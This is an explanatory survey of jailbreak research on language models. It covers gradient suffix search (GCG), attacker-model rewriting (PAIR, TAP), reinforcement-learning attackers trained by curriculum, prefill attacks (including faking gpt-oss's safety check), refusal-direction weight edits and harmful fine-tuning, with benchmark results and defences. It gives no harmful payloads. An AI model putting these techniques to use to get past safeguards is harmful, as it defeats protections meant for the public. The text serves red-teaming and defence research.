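Researchers call this the token-forcing loss. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that restates the request over a longer or shorter target. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many other answers would do just as well, and the suffix would fit only one request. A single agreeing word would be too loose, because a suffix could produce it by getting the model to drop the request and do something harmless. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun.

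The program can use the loss to measure progress even when the model refuses. If a new suffix raises the probability of the agreeing opening from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still refuse practically every time. But the loss falls from 20.7 to 13.8, so the program keeps the change.

The difficulty is deciding which change to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Llama 2 uses, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token in a 20-token suffix. GCG uses gradients to narrow them down. It represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other. The gradient $g_i$ estimates how the loss responds to each number in the list for position $i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ should therefore change the loss by roughly

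$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

The program keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position, 5,120 in all. It picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and adopts the one with the lowest loss. A standard run repeats this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 queries.

Small differences in how an attack searches can have a large effect on its success rate. AutoPrompt, an older method, ranks replacements the same way as GCG but considers only one position in the suffix at each step, while GCG considers all of them. Zou and colleagues tested both on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt made the model output an exact harmful text 3% of the time, and GCG did so 57% of the time. When any attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as success, the rates were 45% and 56%.

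GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests by minimizing the sum of their losses. Zou and colleagues started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, up to 25. The final suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Searching separately for each request succeeded on only 56%, so finding a suffix for the first requests may have made it easier to find one for the later ones.

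A run for a single prompt takes a lot of computing time. One estimate is 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a model with 7 billion weights. Another is 1.8 hours, probably for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Why text is harder to search than images

GCG's approach comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where it is much more effective. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the gradient accurately predicts the effect of such small changes. In text, the program has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a replacement. GCG therefore has to run the model on 512 candidates at every step.

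A program can try to get around this by adjusting the prompt as if it were continuous and then converting the result to the nearest real tokens. Zou and colleagues tried two such methods, PEZ and GBDA. Neither made Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chat model, output any of the target harmful texts exactly, while GCG succeeded on 88% of them. The nearest real tokens evidently don't have the same effect as the continuous prompt.

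Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. They note that simple algorithms that need little compute break defences for image classifiers far better than any person could, whereas people usually do better than such algorithms against language models. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on text, but gradient attacks can still succeed despite being unreliable. Against RPO, a defence that adds protective wording to the prompt, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and their trained attacker 98%.

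GCG needs a model's weights, but an attacker can run it on an open-weight model and try the resulting suffix on a hosted one. Zou and colleagues did this with suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight family. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models. Longer searches sometimes produced suffixes that transferred less well because they fit the search models too closely.

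Later tests found much less transfer. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, tried prompts that GCG had found on Vicuna against GPT-4, and none of 50 worked. They suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG. They also note that GCG's suffixes have no natural meaning, which may make them less likely to work on other models.

### Rewriting by another model

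Prompt rewriting replaces the gradient with a second language model that reads the target's answers. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, call their version PAIR, for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It has four steps:

1. The attacking model writes a prompt, following instructions that suggest a strategy such as role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority.
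2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, assesses what to improve and writes another prompt.

PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with at most three attempts in each, so it never sends more than 90 prompts per request. Against Vicuna-13B, it succeeded on 88 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, averaging ten prompts per success. A success took 34 seconds and cost about three cents. PAIR did much worse on models with stronger refusal training, succeeding on 4% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and none to Claude 2.

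Feedback seems to contribute only modestly to these results. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in an exchange, and very long exchanges did worse because the attacking model began to repeat itself. In one test on Vicuna, Chao and colleagues told the attacking model not to assess its own progress, and the success rate fell only from 93% to 87%. Removing the example jailbreaks from its instructions lowered the rate to 76%. PAIR therefore depends heavily on starting new exchanges and on what people have already learned about jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's tests of hosted models, jailbreaks found with expert guidance were also more likely to work in several subject areas than those found by random search (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

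A more capable model isn't always a better attacker. GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacker than Mixtral or the small Vicuna model. Chao and colleagues suspect that its own safety training interfered, and that getting it to write in the required format was harder.

Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round the attacking model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluating model discards those that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the rest, and the ten best-scoring prompts go on to the next round. There are at most ten rounds. On 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as judge, the results were:

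| Target | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% (14.7 queries) | 98% (11.8 queries) | 98% (256,000 queries) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% (60.0 queries) | 4% (66.4 queries) | 54% (256,000 queries) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6 queries) | 90% (28.8 queries) | Needs the weights |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3 queries) | 94% (16.2 queries) | Needs the weights |

These counts cover only the prompts sent to the target, not TAP's extra work in writing and evaluating prompts. Both of TAP's additions helped. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but on only 48% with a single variation per round. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and needed more than twice as many queries. Off-topic prompts could then score well enough to displace on-topic ones.

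GCG leads on Llama-2-7B-Chat in some tests but not in others. The 54% in the table comes from Chao and colleagues' paper, presumably an earlier version, because GCG's success rate on the same model is only 2% in the current one. The current version uses different requests and a different judge, Llama Guard, which missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a test against human labels. Those misses can't explain the whole drop, but they probably lowered GCG's success rate more than PAIR's, because PAIR has up to 90 chances to produce an answer that the judge flags.

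GCG's suffixes are also easier for a filter to catch, because they look like gibberish. When Chao and colleagues put a filter for improbable text in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. However, someone who has downloaded a model can leave the filter out.

### HarmBench's comparison of 2024

The first large comparison of these attacks under the same conditions came with the HarmBench request set. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences, after finding that earlier papers had used at least nine different test setups. They fixed details that papers had often left open, such as the length of the answer, which alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. These are some of their results on 200 ordinary requests, for models with public weights:

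| Model | Direct request | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 0.1% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5% | 46.9% | 87.0% | 59.0% | 71.4% | 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 71.1% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 97.5% |
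| Zephyr-style model trained against GCG | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 10.5% |

AutoDAN, which improves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, was the strongest of these attacks on Mistral and Zephyr but one of the weakest on Llama 2. No attack worked well on all the models, but each model was vulnerable to at least one. In the last row, GCG never worked on the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against it, but TAP succeeded on more than three quarters of requests. Testing that model only with GCG would have made it look extremely safe.

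PAIR succeeded less often on Zephyr than direct requests did. Zephyr already complied with most direct requests, so rewriting them could help little and could easily change their topic.

Model size made little difference to how often the attacks worked. A full GCG run succeeded about as often on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 as on the 7-billion-weight version, although each step on the larger model takes far more computation. Mazeika and colleagues found large differences between families of models and concluded that training matters much more than size.

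The models were more vulnerable when a request came with supporting material, such as details about a person whom the attacker wanted to deceive. On Llama 2 70B, GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 68% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 36%. This is worrying because a search engine is little help with requests this specific. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching for an answer to each of 20 such requests and found none, but did find answers to half of a sample from AdvBench.

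### What has replaced it

HarmBench's requests are still widely used, but its comparison of attacks is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are obsolete and its list of attacks is far too short. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to August 2026 and counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. They also list common weaknesses of automated attacks on chat models, including high cost, reliance on other models and poor transfer to models with strong safety training.

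Fang and colleagues' AI agents take an average of 28 minutes to add a published attack to a shared test, so the comparison can include new attacks as papers appear. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 published ones.

For comparing models, the closest thing to a new industry standard comes from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. They sent each request plainly and then with known single-message attacks, and calculated a "resilience gap":

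$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

Here NVR is the share of answers that don't violate the safety standard. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three models with 31 billion weights or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it, they may have failed to understand the disguised request, or the judges may have made errors.

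The benchmark averages over 11 known attacks and doesn't develop new ones, so an automated attack could succeed even when the gap is near zero. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR's attacking model learns only within an exchange and starts afresh with the next request. Reinforcement learning makes the improvement permanent by changing the attacking model's weights. The attacking model $\pi_\theta$ writes a prompt $x$, the target $M$ gives an answer $y$, and a judge gives a score $S(x,y)$. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average score as high as possible:

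$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta,\; y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x)}\big[S(x,y)\big]$$

A common training method, GRPO, has the attacking model write a group of prompts for the same request and compares their scores. The standard form gives prompt $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $s_i$ is its score, $\bar{s}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the target refuses every prompt, all the scores are zero and no prompt has an advantage over any other. The attacking model has written a whole group of prompts and learned nothing about which came closest.

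When a model refuses well, all the prompts in a group often fail. If one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, a group of 64 has only a 0.6% chance of containing a success, so the attacking model would learn nothing from more than 99% of training steps. Gradient search doesn't have this problem, because the token-forcing loss changes even when the answer remains a refusal.

One solution is to let the attacking model practise on an easier target. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, made a version of the target that rarely refuses and then restored its refusals in stages. If $W_0$ is the original set of weights and $\Delta W$ is the change that suppresses refusals, the version at strength $\alpha$ has weights

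$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

Training starts at $\alpha = 1$, where the attacking model succeeds easily. Once its average score is high enough, training moves to a smaller $\alpha$, where the target refuses more. The score drops, then recovers as the attacking model adapts, and training moves to a smaller $\alpha$ again. The last stage, at $\alpha = 0$, uses the original target model. Training normally used six versions of the target.

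### What the curriculum achieved

Burzyński and colleagues chose requests about chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs that were very hard to get answered. For each target model, they picked four requests that a lightly trained attacking model had failed to get answered in thousands of tries, but that the target answered readily once the researchers had weakened its refusals. The target could therefore answer these requests, and the attacker's problem was to get past the refusal.

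Qwen3.5-9B attacked two much larger open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. An attempt succeeded only if the answer met every criterion on a strict list, so a vague answer or a mere failure to refuse did not count.

The researchers compared the curriculum with two alternatives. Direct training uses the original target from the start. The other method, the propensity bound or PRBO, also uses a version of the target with weakened refusals, but only to produce sample answers. It then asks how likely the original target would be to give the same answers. If $q$ is the weakened version, the idea rests on the inequality

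$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_M}\big[S(x,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log S(x,y) + \log \frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The right-hand side rises when the original target becomes more likely to give a harmful answer, even if the target has never given one. The attacking model should therefore be able to use it to track progress, as with the token-forcing loss.

For each request and method, Burzyński and colleagues trained three attacking models from different random starting points and had each write 256 prompts for the original target. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates among the four requests:

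| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it, without reasoning | 0% | 0% to 10% | Below 1% to 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | Below 1% to 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% to 16% | About 0% | 26% to 61% |

The curriculum had the highest average in all 12 combinations of target and request. Its success on gpt-oss-120b stands out because half of Fang and colleagues' 30 published attacks never worked on that model, though they used different requests and a different judge. Each rate is for a single prompt, so an attacker who can keep trying may succeed even when the rate is low.

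The comparison with direct training is somewhat one-sided. The researchers selected requests on which a lightly trained attacking model never succeeded, and direct training started with such a model, so it was almost certain to receive no reward at first. They also made sure that the weakened target could answer the selected requests, which helps a curriculum that starts with that target.

Independently trained attacking models tended to arrive at similar, ordinary disguises, often casting the target as an expert or teacher and the request as coursework or research. In one run that the researchers followed closely, early prompts used openly adversarial scenarios and later ones looked increasingly academic. The long automated search produced something close to a false claim to be a researcher, with wording refined over many attempts.

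### Failed runs and a better rival

The curriculum didn't work every time. On Gemma, in five of the eight combinations of request and reasoning setting, at least one of the three attacking models succeeded less than 1% of the time or not at all. In a separate test on Gemma, the researchers used three versions of the target instead of six. All three attacking models reached the original target and then failed, presumably because the last step was too large. When the researchers let the attacking model move on after a low average score, one run in three failed before it reached the original target.

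PRBO's poor results surprised the researchers, who investigated them with one request to gpt-oss-120b on which the curriculum always succeeded. The attacking model often refused to write jailbreaks, even at the end of training. They first trained it not to refuse, but only one of three runs then had any success. Quadrupling the number of prompts per training step didn't help in any of the three runs.

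PRBO did better than the curriculum when one attacking model trained on several requests at once. Burzyński and colleagues trained on eight requests and tested on 39 others that the attacking model had never seen. These were the average success rates on the new requests:

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it, without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
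| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

On gpt-oss-120b, direct training even did slightly better than the curriculum. This is probably because a mixed set of requests contains some easy ones, which the attacking model can learn from before it succeeds on the harder ones. The researchers hadn't screened these requests for difficulty as they had the single ones. A curriculum therefore seems most useful for getting an answer to one particularly hard request.

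Training an attacking model on one request cost about $50, compared with three cents for PAIR, and training one on several requests cost about $200. But a model trained on several requests can also write prompts for related ones without further training, which spreads the training cost over more requests. If every request were equally hard, an attacking model trained with PRBO would need fewer than two prompts per success on average against either target.

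An AI judge determined the success rates, and no chemist checked the answers. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the targets. Other judges tended to give that target's answers lower scores, so the success rates for gpt-oss-120b may be somewhat too high. Judge models agreed with each other on 78% to 90% of pass-or-fail decisions. Leniency in the judge can't easily explain why one training method succeeded and another never did.

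The curriculum requires access to the target's weights, because the researchers make the easier versions by altering the target. The resulting prompts are ordinary text, so they could also work on a business's hosted copy of the same model, where users can't change the weights. Someone running their own copy has less reason to search for these prompts, because the version at the start of the curriculum already answers most harmful requests when asked directly.

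## What can an attacker do with the weights that a prompt cannot?

An attacker who has a model's weights can get past its refusals without searching for a prompt that works. They can write the start of the answer themselves, edit the model to suppress the internal activity that leads to refusals, or train it further until it complies. The first method takes almost no computation beyond running the model. The other two change the model permanently, and the attacker can share the altered copy with anyone.

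### Why the opening of an answer matters

Because each token depends on the text before it, the probability of a complete answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{1:k} \mid x)\cdot P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{1:k})$$

The first factor is the chance that the model opens with the tokens $y_{1:k}$, and the second is the chance that it then continues with the rest. Suppose refusal training has cut the chance of an agreeing opening to one in a million, but the model still gives harmful help 90% of the time after such an opening. Someone who only sends the request will get help by this route about once in 1.1 million tries. A prefill attack fixes the opening, so only the second factor matters and the attack succeeds 90% of the time.

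GCG searches for a suffix that raises the same first factor, but an attacker who can prefill the answer doesn't need to search. Some hosted services also allow prefills, but they can withdraw the option, whereas someone running a downloaded model always has it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness they called shallow alignment. They found that models' predictions on harmful answers before and after safety training differed most in the first few tokens. They also found that models that had only been pretrained gave far fewer harmful answers when their answers were started with the opening words of a refusal. Pretrained models can evidently already continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve a lot just by getting them to start one.

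Newer models' refusals seem to extend somewhat beyond the first few tokens of an answer. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) began every answer from Llama-3.1-8B with the same generic agreement. The success rate on HarmBench rose only from 7% to 11%. If refusal training had affected only the first few tokens, almost any agreeing opening should have worked, so the model must often have gone back to refusing after that opening.

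### FAR.AI's tests of 50 models

Prefill attacks are much more successful when the attacker can choose among many openings. In their February 2026 study, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used the 179 requests in ClearHarm, which mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each strategy had five variants per request, making 115 openings for each request. A publicly available model with its refusals already removed wrote most of the openings, so the attack took little human skill.

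One judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for helpfulness to a harmful purpose, and a second gave a yes or no. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and got a yes. The input to both judges left out the opening that the attacker had supplied, so the harmful help had to be in the text that the model added.

The baseline was 115 tries at each request without a prefill, which is a much better comparison than a single try. Across those tries, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once on 83% of requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently.

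Prefilling raised the success rate on every family of models. The any-attack rate, which counts a request as broken if any opening worked, was nearly 100% for almost all of the large recent models. The best-attack rate, which counts only the single most successful strategy, was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, with a best-attack rate of 32% and an any-attack rate of 75%.

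The wording of the opening strongly affected the success rate. Across six large models, a generic agreement succeeded on an average of 20% of requests, in line with Kuo and colleagues' weak results. An agreement that named the subject of the request averaged 47%, and the best of the more elaborate strategies averaged 74%. Strategies that scrambled the text usually failed.

Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. In one Qwen3 reasoning family, the larger models were actually easier to break. The detailed results for Qwen3-Base, a family released without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, help to explain why size offers so little protection:

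| Qwen3-Base model | Five direct tries (best group) | Best prefill strategy, five variants | 115 direct tries | All 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.0% | 82.7% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.7B | 64.8% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| 4B | 48.6% | 89.4% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 8B | 42.5% | 93.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| 14B | 33.5% | 89.4% | 92.2% | 100% |

With five direct requests, the 14B model gave harmful help about half as often as the smallest model, but with a prefill it did so more often than the smallest. With 115 tries, direct requests worked nearly as well as prefills, so the main benefit of a prefill here was that it took fewer tries.

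These models also show that a prefill does more than overcome refusal training. Pretrained models don't always answer questions, and a prefill that introduces an answer makes them more likely to give one. This effect could explain some of the increase on assistant models, but it can't explain much of it for those that reliably answer harmless questions.

The study's requests were for fairly general information, so the results may not carry over to specialised technical problems. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, but Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

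### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before its final answer, so an attacker can prefill either one. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically produced harmful text in their reasoning but often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the harmful text was usually well organised, with numbered steps or working code. That seems right for open-weight models, since anyone running one can read its reasoning. On a service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only a refusal.

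gpt-oss-120b was much more resistant to this version of the attack. Even with all 115 openings available, it succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually explained in its reasoning why it should not help and then refused. But when the researchers skipped the reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer, the any-attack rate rose to at least 99%. OpenAI had trained the model to reason about safety rules before answering, and an attacker who controls the text can simply leave that step out.

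Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b less capable. Without a prefill, it solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500. With a prefill and no reasoning, its score was 10 to 54 percentage points lower, depending on the prefill. On GPQA's science questions, the average loss was about 15 points. This loss hinders an attacker who needs the model to work something out, but matters less to one who wants facts that it has memorised.

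A prefill designed for gpt-oss avoided most of this loss. Struppek and colleagues noticed that the model usually begins with a short safety check, so they supplied an imitation check that found the request allowed. This prefill succeeded on 92% of requests, as many as the best general strategy, and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. Its answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies.

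The same approach worked on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. A custom prefill raised the success rate from 32% to 55%, and ending the reasoning early raised it to 84%. The model did resist general prefills, but an attacker who had studied how it reasons could overcome that resistance. The researchers say that writing the gpt-oss prefill took no extensive prompt engineering.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

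FAR.AI found the same weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much newer and larger model, in a test published on November 9, 2026. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that a prefill raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% and worked in every threat domain tested.

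The 99.4% figure is a maximum. But this attack was simpler than the ones in the February study, which had a different set of openings for each request. This one used the same short text every time, so someone else could copy it without writing anything new. The same was true of the prefill that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The model's size protects it from some attackers because they lack the hardware to run it, not because its refusals are stronger. Even at four bits per weight, its 3 trillion weights take up 1.5 terabytes, about the combined memory of 19 graphics processors that could each run gpt-oss-120b. Few people have that at home, though they can rent it or use a hosting company that allows prefills. Anyone who can run the model can prefill it without extra hardware, but training it further takes considerably more.

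### The refusal direction

An attacker can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, without any further training. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests along a single direction. When they removed the activity along this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones as well. An attacker can make the removal permanent by changing the weights, which hobbyists call "abliteration."

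*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, which suggests that the single-direction account is too simple. Kuo and colleagues also show that the choice of edit matters. They made up to 96 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B, varying the layer and strength of the edit. On a version of the model with extra protection, a single edit chosen at random succeeded on 4% or 5% of requests, but at least one edit succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests, depending on the request set.

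Kuo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of an edited small Llama model as it processed 100 harmful requests. On requests where the edit worked, this activity had become more like the model's activity on harmless requests. But the model still refused some requests that showed the same shift. The shift therefore seems to help the attacker but isn't always enough to prevent a refusal.

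None of this makes refusals much harder to remove in practice. An attacker can try several edits and keep the best without a complete theory of refusal. With ten edits chosen on a separate set of requests, Kuo and colleagues had on average 85% of the success they had with all 96 edits. An attacker can also download a model that someone else has edited, as Struppek and colleagues did. Within five tries per request and with no prefill, edited versions of gpt-oss-120b gave harmful help on 98% of requests, compared with 92% for the non-reasoning Qwen3-Next and 78% for the reasoning one.

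The edited models were about as compliant as prefilled ones, but neither method consistently gave better answers. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled model's answers higher 87% of the time. For Qwen3-Next, it rated the edited model's answers higher, 86% of the time for the non-reasoning version and 92% for the reasoning one. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

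Removing the refusal direction also works on agents. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) tests four families of open-weight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require software tools. The models refused 29% to 85% of the tasks before the change and 0% to 3% after it. They largely kept their general knowledge and accuracy in using tools. The altered gpt-oss-120b completed up to 73% of the harmful tasks. This is stronger evidence of danger than compliance alone, because a model can agree to a task and then fail at it.

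### Fine-tuning and the ability that remains

An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. A few dozen examples are enough to undo much of its refusal training. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also tested removing the refusal direction. Both methods sharply increased compliance with dangerous biology requests, and the models largely kept their knowledge.

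To estimate what an attacker gains, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two measurements:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is measured with open-ended versions of questions from the same set. A model's effective dangerous capability is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance, and the safety gap is the increase in that product after the attack. For example, if a model's accuracy stays at 70% and fine-tuning raises its compliance from 10% to 90%, its effective dangerous capability rises from 7% to 63%, a gap of 56 points.

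The gap widened with size across models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, because larger models knew more and removing their refusals released more. The absolute numbers are less meaningful, since a model that never refused and guessed at random among four options would score 25%. The product also doesn't measure whether the open-ended answers were correct. But the trend with size is probably real, because guessing adds about as much to a small model's score as to a large one's.

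*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of such attacks. It is the primary source for the University of Waterloo's August 2026 report that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 open-weight models. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For nearly every combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on the MMLU-Pro test fell by no more than a tenth.

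Every model was vulnerable to at least one of nine attacks. StrongREJECT's judge scores answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they are, and each model's average score under its most effective attack was above 0.74. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defence, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with elements of a jailbreak. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, even with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals somewhat, so a business can weaken a model's refusals without intending to.

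The models may have lost a little ability, since the limit allowed a relative loss of up to a tenth, which would take a model that scores 59% down to 53%. Hossain and colleagues also had to search for attacks that stayed within this limit. When they searched only for the most harmful result, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which would leave an assistant that complies with harmful requests but isn't much help with them. They justify relying on MMLU-Pro by noting that when it fell by at least a tenth, scores for skills such as coding and mathematics usually did too. Those skills could still have declined in cases where MMLU-Pro did not.

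The count of 21 also includes pretrained models and five experimental versions of the same Llama model, so it covers fewer popular assistants than it seems to. The paper reports smaller tests on two larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models, but the two larger models tested are still much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

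In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) gives an estimate of about $1,200 for removing the safeguards from a recent large model. The source is a personal blog post about Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, so the exact amount shouldn't carry much weight. The tests give clearer evidence of what an attacker would gain. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. More generally, the UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections cheaply, but the effort varies and isn't always clear.

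### Defences that expected fine-tuning

Several research groups have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. In their May 2026 paper testing generic prefills, Kuo and colleagues examined two of these defences. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, so the attacker ends up with a useless model. Both defences assume the attacker will fine-tune the model.

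Kuo and colleagues edited the weights instead. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the success rate before the edit and after it:

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against this attack. Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a smaller model with TAR. The summary omits that the model with TAR already gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack.

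TAR did better, but it's hard to say by how much, because a second table in the same paper gives success rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what should be the same attack. TAR also made the model much less capable. The TAR model scored 47% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The weight edit itself lowered the ordinary model's score by only one point.

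The scoring behind these success rates favours the attacker, because a request counted as broken if any of the 96 edited versions of the model gave a harmful answer. That gave the judge 96 chances to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful, and the paper doesn't describe giving the unedited models as many tries. Still, the extra tries can't explain the whole increase. With one edit, chosen in advance, the attack on SEAM succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, the edit chosen this way succeeded on only 8%, but ten edits were enough for 93%.

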